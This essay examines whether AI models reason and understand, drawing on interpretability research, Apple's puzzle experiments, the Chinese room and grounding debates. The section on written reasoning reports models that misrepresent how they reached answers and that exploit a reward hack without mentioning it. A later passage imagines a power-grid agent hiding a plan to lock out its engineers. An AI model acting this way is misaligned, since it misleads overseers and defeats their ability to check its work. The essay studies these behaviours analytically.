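Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but they had not used this weaker notion to prove something about all colourings. Each line of the argument is useless without the others, and a human mathematician would get credit for an idea like using measurable colourings as an intermediate step.

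The length of some proofs produced with AI is further evidence against the idea that these systems only retrieve text. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a simple estimate. (Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498.) The version written in Lean, a proof-checking language, runs to 17.4 million lines. There was no existing text of the proof to imitate, and Lean would have rejected it if any step were false.

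Mathematics suits AI models unusually well, however, because developers can automatically reward correct answers in training, and a model working on a proof can use a proof checker to find its own mistakes. We can't infer that a model that proves a theorem about infinite-dimensional spaces would also give sound advice on a divorce, where no program can check the answer.

### Tracing a two-step question

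A finished proof doesn't show how the network produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, investigates how an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered a much easier question. The researchers gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but the model could have learned to go directly from Dallas to Austin because the two names appear together in a great deal of text.

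The researchers trained a second network to re-express the model's activations as a large set of features, each of which tends to be active for something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the others and to the final word. Features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

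These calculations relied on a substitute network, so they could have been wrong about the real one. The researchers therefore intervened in Claude itself, much as Li and colleagues did when they edited the Othello network's board. They suppressed the features for Texas and put in features for California, which they had recorded while the model processed a similar sentence about Oakland. The sentence still said Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". When they put in Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". Putting in the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although they had to amplify those features more than the ones for American states.

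When the researchers replaced the place in the middle step with another, the model's answer changed to the new place's capital. If the model had relied only on the shortcut, its answer would have stayed the same. The answer therefore depended on the intermediate step, so on this question the model was reasoning in the sense used here.

The same researchers found a simple kind of planning. When the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", were active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Although the model wrote one token at a time, it wrote the early words of the line to fit a last word it had not yet written.

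These cases are hand-picked. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is unclear how the model handles the rest. Later work suggests that the result is not peculiar to one model. When researchers working with Anthropic released the tracing software in 2025, they found a similar route through Texas in Gemma 2, a small Google model. Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for something more abstract in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave a version of Llama 3 sequences that follow a rule, such as "cat lamp cat, river shoe river, spoon tree", where the next word should be "spoon". Some parts of the network converted the words into something like the variables A and B, others continued the pattern using those variables, and a third group looked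 up which word the predicted variable stood for.

A review by Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, concludes that language models contain circuits that support multi-step symbolic reasoning. It also says that researchers are still far from explaining everything the models do.

Models are limited in what they can do without writing anything down. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on invented facts, such as who is married to whom and where each person was born, and put the facts in separate documents. When asked where somebody's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer at once, but they combined the facts successfully if they could write out the intermediate step. The models therefore relied on the written step for reasoning they could not do internally.

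### Written reasoning that misreports how a model got its answer

The steps a model writes out are often not a faithful record of how it reached its answer, so people can't rely on them to find out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum, the other determined that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schoolbooks explain addition this way, and the training text contains many such explanations.

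In a more misleading example, researchers asked the model for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and mentioned that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine without a calculator. It wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated it, then multiplied by five to get 4. The tracing showed that it got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how common such omissions are in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had clearly influenced it, but in these cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 percent. The researchers also trained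 a model on tasks in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The model learned to exploit this in more than 99 percent of cases, but on most of the tasks its written reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

People misreport their reasons too. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Most chose a pair towards the right and credited the quality of the fabric. This doesn't show that people cannot reason. Similarly, evidence that a model's written reasoning misreports how it reached an answer doesn't settle whether the model went through intermediate steps. In the cosine example it clearly did, but the steps ran in the wrong direction and the model did not report them.

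We should therefore be careful with the explanations that companies publish alongside their mathematical results. OpenAI released a model's narration of its thinking for each of the ten problems, and Anthropic published an appendix in which Claude explains how it arrived at a result about the Riemann zeta function in August 2026. A narration can help readers follow a proof, and Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but Lean doesn't check whether the narration is true.

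### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, is the best-known experimental case against AI reasoning and got a great deal of press coverage. The researchers studied what the industry calls reasoning models, which developers train to write pages of working before they answer. Questions from standard mathematics tests may have leaked into the training text, and nobody can make them harder in precise steps. Shojaee and colleagues therefore used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, and wrote simulators to check every move.

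The puzzle that everyone remembers is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player first moves the top n − 1 discs out of the way, then moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 discs back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, this gives

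$$M(n)=2M(n-1)+1,\qquad M(1)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M(n)=2^n-1$$

Two discs need 3 moves, three need 7, ten need 1,023, and fifteen need 32,767. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, but the method stays the same.

The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting client-agent pairs across a river in a small boat. In the river puzzle, no client may be with another client's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times at each size. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model that answers more directly. Models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

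On the easiest puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well as those with it or better, and used far fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the models with written reasoning did better. Every model failed every time on puzzles beyond a certain size. Claude with written reasoning solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five discs, but almost never with ten.

Three further findings are harder to dismiss than the scores. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models wrote more, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving a model the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, so that it only had to follow the steps, hardly helped. The number of moves in a solution also did not predict where a model would fail. Claude could make about a hundred correct moves in the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi before its first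 mistake, yet it went wrong after about four moves of a river puzzle that takes only eleven. The researchers suspected that Claude had seen many examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training and few of the river puzzle, which would explain the difference if it were relying on memory.

### Replies to Apple

Alex Lawsen replied first, publishing *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* within days and crediting Claude as a co-author. Lawsen later explained that it had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. But it made one correct and quite damaging point, that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

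Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room, and that some had written that they were stopping because the list of moves was getting too long. We can check how far this goes. If it takes about ten tokens to write down a move, the numbers look like this:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution if each move is 99.5% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
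| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | below 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | below 0.1% |

Writing out the solution for fifteen discs would take five times the 64,000 tokens available, so failing at that size is not evidence about whether the models can reason. The solution for ten discs would fit easily, so the output limit can't explain why the models failed at ten.

The last column suggests a better explanation. A model that makes one mistake in every 200 moves will usually solve the puzzle with five discs and almost never with ten. The apparent sudden collapse may come from a small, steady error rate adding up over a thousand moves. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves if they had to write them out without a board to look at. This doesn't explain the river puzzle, where Claude made a mistake almost at once.

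Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for fifteen discs, and they did so in under 5,000 tokens. The test shows that failing to write out all 32,767 moves doesn't mean a model lacks the method. But it is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the experiments with changes that addressed the objections. When the researchers left out the impossible river puzzles, models easily solved versions with more than a hundred pairs. But when models were allowed to solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, to get around the output limit, they still struggled at around eight discs. Apple's river result was therefore partly due to a design mistake, while its Tower of Hanoi result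 was mostly sound for the models of the time.

Later systems have got much further. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked a small, cheap OpenAI model for one move at a time, repeating each request until one answer was clearly the most common. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model did not have to discover it. But the experiment confirms that accumulated slips contributed a good deal to the earlier failures, and that the software around a model can remove such slips.

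The mathematics of 2026 is stronger evidence against the view, which many readers took from the Apple experiment, that long problems are beyond language models in principle. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote 31 million tokens over two sessions for the August result on the zeta function. At ten tokens a move, that would be enough to write out the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with twenty-one discs. This doesn't prove that the same model could solve the puzzle in one go, since in its work on the zeta function it could stop, test its ideas and start again. But it could not have used those tokens to find a new theorem if long problems were beyond it in principle.

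### Uneven abilities

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a more careful case that doesn't depend on any one experiment. (Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrot paper, is a different person.) In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she accepts that AI has won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems. That leaves the question of why systems capable of this also make mistakes that no person with the same abilities would make. A person who is good at one thing is usually good at similar things, but this often isn't true of AI, and researchers call such a profile "jagged".

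One of Mitchell's examples comes from an earlier paper by several of the same Apple researchers, who added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five and got 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such remarks than on the originals. The remark should have made no difference to a model that had worked out what the problem was about, so the mistake suggests that the models that made it were matching the wording to a familiar type of sum in which one subtracts whatever comes after "but".

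Mitchell also argues that the usual tests overstate AI's abilities. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones, presumably because it had seen the earlier ones or something close to them. A system can also be right for the wrong reasons. One network learned to recognise malignant skin lesions partly by detecting rulers, which doctors tend to place next to lesions that worry them. In a podcast interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Mitchell also mentions Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements its questioners made without realising it.

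These criticisms apply much less to the new mathematics. The answer to an open problem can't have leaked into the training text, because nobody had found it. It is also hard for a proof to be right for the wrong reasons, because the proof consists of its reasons, and Lean checks them all. Mitchell's argument still applies to reliability. A company that announces its successes without counting its failures shows what its system can do at its best, but not how often it fails.

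AI abilities were still uneven in July 2026, when Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The conjecture says that if a certain quantity calculated from a set of polynomials, the Jacobian determinant, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then the polynomials can be undone by other polynomials. Mathematicians had searched for a counterexample for decades without success, but checking one mostly takes careful algebra. The blogger minimaxir (2026) gave the counterexample to a range of models. Seven confirmed that it works, five miscalculated the determinant and insisted that the counterexample was invalid because the determinant was not constant, and another was still writing when it reached its length limit.

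### What a failure can prove

The kiwi example is not enough to show that a model doesn't reason at all. People's reasoning also depends on irrelevant details, and we conclude only that it is patchy. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards and have to decide which ones to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most adults get it wrong. When the cards represent drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, most get it right, although the logic is the same.

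"AI cannot reason" is a claim about every task, so one clear case of reasoning refutes it, however many other tasks AI fails. "AI reasons reliably" is also a general claim, and the kiwi example refutes it. In much of the public argument, one side gives valid counterexamples to the first claim and the other gives valid counterexamples to the second.

Failures are still informative if researchers find out what caused them. Keller and Eisenmann describe an example from a test of whether models can keep track of what other people believe. A person finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 got this right, but when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that the person expected chocolate. Ullman took this as evidence that the model had no grasp of beliefs. Other researchers later found that many such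 errors disappeared when they told the models that people can see what is in a transparent bag. The models had been missing that fact, and their reasoning about beliefs was better than it had looked.

Blaming a system's failures on facts missing from the prompt has limits, because a person who has to supply the missing fact every time is doing part of the reasoning. A system that needs to be told that small kiwis count as kiwis should not manage a company's accounts unsupervised, even if it can solve problems about infinite-dimensional spaces.

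### Reasoning unlike a person's

Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence", and the evidence mostly supports the view that it reasons differently from people. The network that added 36 and 59 estimated the size of the sum and worked out its last digit separately, which is not the method children learn at school. People who make an error like the one about the kiwis can usually see it once someone points it out, and people who can prove new theorems seldom make such errors.

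The proofs can be strange. The 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), who is married to Moshkovitz, quotes her first impression: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." She complained that much of it was unclear and that it mentioned earlier papers without discussing them. Aaronson expects mathematicians will need years to turn the proof of the Riemann hypothesis into ideas they can explain to each other.

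Some of the strangeness of these proofs may come from bad writing. Gasarch reports that Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has written a step-by-step explanation of the operator that settled the invariant subspace problem. The plane-colouring argument fits into three lines that any mathematician can follow. People need to understand a proof eventually for it to be of much use to them, but it can be correct before anyone understands it, and a system that found it by inhuman means has still found it. Whether such a system has any experience is a separate question.

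### Which denials are false

AI can solve some problems whose solutions are not in its training text, and its answers sometimes depend on intermediate steps. Someone who still says that AI does not reason must mean that it doesn't reason like a person, or that real reasoning requires consciousness. The first claim is largely true and the second is a definition of reasoning, but neither is a reason to expect AI to fail at a task that takes many steps.

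The doubts about reliability still hold, because nobody can yet predict well which easy problem a model will fail after solving a hard one, and success is best documented on problems whose answers software can check. The doubts about written reasoning also hold, and they make the agent in charge of the power grid harder to oversee. Its engineers might read its reasoning to catch a plan to lock them out, but they could find several sensible paragraphs about network security and no mention of the reward.

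## Understanding and grounded experience

Someone can accept that AI has proved new theorems and still feel that it doesn't know what it is talking about, because it has never seen rain or eaten bread. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi illustrates this feeling with a patient who discovers that their doctor has never encountered a human body. The doctor has only learned from millions of patient reports how a diagnosis usually sounds. Most patients would look for another doctor, even if the advice so far had been good.

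They could be worried about functional understanding, because the doctor might go badly wrong with an unusual case. They could be worried about grounding, because the doctor's word "liver" might have no real connection to livers. Or they could be worried about felt experience, because a doctor who had never had a body could hardly know what pain feels like. An AI system could fail on one of these and pass on another.

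### Two meanings of "experience"

Functional understanding is the ability to use information correctly, and grounding is the connection between words and the things they refer to. A system has felt experience if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like for a person to taste coffee.

In people, contact with things and experience of them usually go together, but not always. Some people with damage to the brain's visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can point to objects there far more accurately than by guessing. Their eyes keep them in contact with the objects, but they have no visual experience that they can report. In a vivid dream, people have plenty of experience but hardly any contact with the things they dream about. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*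 (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born blind, who have never seen a colour, represented colour concepts much as sighted people do.

The word "experience" covers both contact and feeling. An experienced plumber has handled a lot of pipes, while someone who experiences pain feels it. This double meaning makes the following argument look stronger than it is:

1. Language models have no experience of the world.
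2. Nothing can understand the world without experience.
3. Language models therefore do not understand the world.

People usually support the first premise by pointing out that models learn from text, which is a point about contact. The second premise seems plausible because they think of feelings, such as what it is like to smell bread or burn a hand. If "experience" means contact in both premises, the argument is valid, but giving a model a camera or a robot arm might make the first premise false. If it means feeling in both, learning from text is no longer much of a reason to accept the first premise, because nobody has shown that it rules out feeling. People can also make the same mistake in reverse and conclude that a robot with cameras and touch sensors must feel something.

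### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the most famous argument against machine understanding in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape and passes back the ones the rules specify. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a native speaker.

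1. Searle carries out every step of a program that answers questions in Chinese.
2. Searle does not understand Chinese.
3. If running a program were enough for understanding, Searle would understand Chinese by running this one.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

The most common reply rejects the third premise. Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, so any understanding would belong to the whole system of person, rules and records. Searle answered that a person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside one head, and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the head might then contain two minds, one of which understands Chinese without the other noticing. They can't demonstrate this, but what the English speaker notices isn't enough to rule it out.

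Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with cameras and motors. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the room as more characters, and that the person inside could move the robot's arm without knowing it. A third reply imagines a program that copies the activity of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought this would only be a simulation, and that nobody gets wet in a simulated storm. His opponents point out that a simulated calculation still produces a real sum. The two sides disagree about whether simulating understanding also produces real understanding. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does, but he thought the brain does so through its biology.

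The picture of a person with a rulebook also makes the process seem much smaller than it is. A language model with 7 billion weights does roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person who did one per second without stopping would need about 440 years to write a single token. Few people have reliable intuitions about what a process of that size can amount to.

Searle's Chinese room story assumes that the room's answers are perfect, which means the room has functional understanding. People therefore misuse the story when they cite it as a reason to expect AI to get things wrong. The room lacks whatever Searle has when he reads English, which is closer to felt experience. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that Searle leaves "understanding" unexplained, and they set the Chinese room aside to focus on a narrower problem.

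### The symbol grounding problem

That narrower problem comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 asked whether someone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word leads to more characters, and looking those up leads to more again. Harnad called this a merry-go-round. The argument runs as follows:

1. The symbols in a computer program connect only to other symbols.
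2. A symbol has a meaning of its own only if it, or the symbols that define it, connect to something other than symbols.
3. The symbols in a program therefore have no meaning of their own, and get whatever meaning they have from the people who read them.

Some early programs connected words to objects. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, could obey commands such as "Pick up a big red block" by moving virtual blocks. But Winograd had specified by hand which words went with which blocks, and the blocks existed only inside the program.

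Harnad, unlike Searle, thought the problem had a solution. A system could connect its basic words to an ability to recognise things through its senses, and then define other words in terms of these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can identify a zebra the first time they see one, after reading that it looks like a horse with stripes. Harnad thought neural networks might be good at recognition.

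Today's language models are neural networks and don't use symbols in Harnad's sense. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training moves the vectors of words with similar uses closer together, so "red" ends up near "orange". In a program like SHRDLU, the two words are arbitrary labels. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this difference but argue that it doesn't connect the vectors to the things words refer to, because it only relates numbers to other numbers. They call this the vector grounding problem.

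They also doubt Harnad's solution. If a computer links the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse, it has connected one internal state to another, and we still need to explain why either is about horses.

### The octopus and the bear

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it gradually becomes good at predicting the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well. Then an angry bear chases the other islander, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what a bear or a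 stick is.

1. Meaning is a relation between the form of words and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate.
2. A model that trains only on text has access only to the form.
3. Nothing can learn a relation from only one side of it.
4. A model that trains only on text therefore cannot learn meaning.

The story supports two different conclusions. One is a prediction that a system that has learned only from text will fail in situations that are new to it. Bender and Koller sent a similar plea about a bear to GPT-2 and got useless answers. They also expected the octopus to fail if an islander asked how to build a catapult for coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. The octopus may fail only because it had too little text. It had followed the conversations of only two people, while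 a chatbot's training text surely includes a good deal of advice about bears.

The other conclusion is that even an octopus that gave perfect advice would mean nothing by it. Good performance cannot refute this, so critics attack the third premise. One side of a relation can reveal a lot about the other if the other side helped shape it. This is how a network could recover the Othello board from lists of moves. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers gave GPT-3, which was trained only on text, a few colour words with the three numbers that screens use to display them. Red, for instance, is 255, 0, 0. GPT-3 did well at producing the numbers for other colour words. It did similarly well with words for directions on a small grid of text characters, even when the researchers rotated the grid.

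GPT-3 had evidently learned from text how colours relate to one another. But having the same structure as something is not enough to represent it. A row of eight dots has the same structure as eight stations on a railway line and as the eight planets in order from the sun, but it represents neither until something links it to one of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore don't base their argument on structure alone.

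### What text can connect a model to

Part of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for at least five things. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate them:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word to | Example for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements | What a dog looks like |
| Relational | Other words | "Pet", "furry" |
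| Communicative | What the other speaker means | Two people making sure they mean the same dog |
| Epistemic | A store of facts | A database entry on dogs |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding solves the problem of how a language model's words come to be about the world, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to other representations. When a chatbot company advertises that its answers are "grounded" in search results, it means epistemic grounding, which helps with accuracy but doesn't solve this problem.

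Philosophers who study how mental states come to be about things mostly agree on two conditions. First, the state must be causally linked to the thing so that it carries information about it, and the system must use that information. Second, the state must have a function that it acquired through learning or selection. The function matters because a state that represents something must be capable of being wrong, and carrying information doesn't ensure that. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake. Certain cells in the visual cortex, however, have the function of detecting edges, because evolution favoured animals whose cells did so. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, that is an error.

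Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models have the causal link to the world, through the people who wrote the training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others have said or written, yet our sentences about uranium are about uranium. A model is one more link in the chain that connects those words to uranium. The chain reaches the world in both cases, but critics can fairly reply that a person who reads about uranium has already learned words such as "metal" and "heavy" by handling metal and heavy things, while a model trained only on text has to rely on other people for every word.

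The second ingredient is harder to find in pretraining, which trains a model to predict the next token. If a web page states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, "Sydney" is the correct prediction, and training penalizes the model for predicting "Canberra", the actual capital. A model trained this way can make a wrong prediction about the text, but it is unclear whether it can be wrong about Australia.

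### Feedback on answers and actions

Later training can connect a language model's words to the world. When human raters mark a chatbot down for false statements, answering "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital is a mistake because the capital is Canberra, even if a web page said otherwise. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that models with this kind of training can refer to things in the world, even if they have never processed an image. The model doesn't have to be especially accurate, just as a prey animal's alarm response is about predators even if it often goes off when none is near.

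They suggest that a prompt can also do this temporarily. The examples of colour words and numbers did not change GPT-3's weights, but they gave it a task where success depended on what colours are like. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that they stop well short of claiming that models understand.

One objection to the argument from ratings is that raters reward what looks true to them. If they share a false belief, the model learns to repeat it. Another is that this kind of training may change too little. Xu and colleagues point out that it usually includes a penalty for moving far from the earlier model:

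$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward, as in other reinforcement learning. The second penalizes the new model for moving its probabilities away from those of π_ref, the model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Xu and colleagues think that, because of this penalty, what a model learns still comes mainly from text. This is a good objection to the idea that ratings teach a model much about the world. It is weaker against Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose argument requires only that the ratings set a standard of truth.

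Agents get a more direct kind of feedback. When a coding agent runs a program that crashes, the error message depends on what the computer did, not on anyone's opinion. The imaginary agent that runs a power grid would read meters and operate switches. If it treated an overloaded line as normal, part of a city could lose power, and the next readings would show the outage. Searle could still say that the meter readings are just more characters coming into the room. But an engineer can check whether the agent's word "overload" has anything to do with overloads by comparing what the agent does with the state of the line.

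### Images and sound

Many language models now train on images and sound as well as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this is neither necessary nor enough to connect words to things. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. Researchers collect these recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. The network would have a rich link between the word "football" and the sight, sound and movements of a kick. Yet it would have learned only from recordings, just as a text-only model learns only from text, and nothing in its training would check its predictions against an actual football.

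They grant that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but they argue that this is a difference of degree, because text already contains a surprising amount of the same information. They cite a comparison of 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. Researchers could translate between the two kinds of internal representation with a simple linear formula, and the match improved as the models got larger.

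Training on images seems to help models with some things. Xu and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and Google to rate thousands of words on 18 features, such as how strongly people experience the thing by sight or smell, and compared the ratings with people's. GPT-4, which was trained on images, matched people better than the text-only GPT-3.5, and it improved most on features related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in the improvement. For Google's Gemini and its text-only predecessor PaLM, the figure was only 26 percent. The models in each pair differed in many ways besides images, and the companies have disclosed little about their training, so the comparison cannot show that the images caused the improvement.

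### Robots

If someone tells a robot to put an object in the green bin, we can watch where the object goes. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2, a model that can control a humanoid robot's whole body. In its example, a person asks Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", and the robot walks to a table and picks up the watering can. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the system can adapt to a new robot body within a few hours, so its use of words like "pick up" does not depend on one particular body.

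Google DeepMind released the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on November 10, 2026. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Apollo 2 used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and placed them in other containers in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96 percent of the time. In more than 200 other tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box, success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than an earlier system's, depending on the type of task.

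Google DeepMind did not disclose how many times the robot tried the factory task, so the 96 percent success rate is hard to interpret. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80 percent. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the true rate is probably at least 94 percent. Even a true rate of 96 percent would mean one failure in every 25 attempts, which is a lot for a car factory.

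Gemini Robotics is a specialised model, so its success doesn't show how much general-purpose language models have learned about movement. Suppose a general-purpose model controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in more than half of its attempts at a range of tasks. This would suggest that its words have some connection to objects and movements, because a system without that connection should fail almost every time. The model would still be too unreliable for most practical uses, and tasks are harder in a real kitchen than in a simulation.

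Robots settle the practical question of whether AI can have contact with the physical world, at least for the tasks they can do, but not the philosophical question of whether it understands that world. Searle would say, as he did in 1980, that a body isn't enough for understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think a body isn't enough, because what matters to them is whether the system's internal states have acquired the function of representing the things around it. Training that rewards a robot for picking up the right bracket looks like a good way to give its internal states that function.

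### How closely models' concepts match people's

The best-known study of what a model misses by learning mostly from text is by Xu and colleagues, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used two large collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine the thing is. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience things through each of six senses and through movements of five parts of the body. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same questions, using about 5,500 words from the first collection and about 4,400 from the second.

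Agreement between a model and people was measured as a correlation, which is 1 if both rank the words in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. GPT-4 reached 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for movements of the hand and arm.

People disagree too, so the researchers also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The table shows in how many cases they found no sign that the model did worse.

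| Type of feature | All four models | GPT-4 only |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Models clearly did worse on the senses and worst on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement was hardest because people seldom write about how they move, or because such knowledge depends more on having a body. Only GPT-4 had any successes with senses and movement. Gemini was also trained on images and had none, so images alone cannot explain GPT-4's results. The researchers collected the GPT ratings in 2023, but DeepSeek-V3, a much later model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

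The researchers first asked the same question that people had answered, which was to what extent "you experience" a thing with a given sense. The model replied that it had no biological body and could not, so they changed the wording to ask how far "human beings experience" it. The ratings therefore test what models have learned about human senses, which is a kind of functional understanding. They are not evidence about whether a model feels anything, although readers would easily get that impression from a headline that AI "can't experience a flower".

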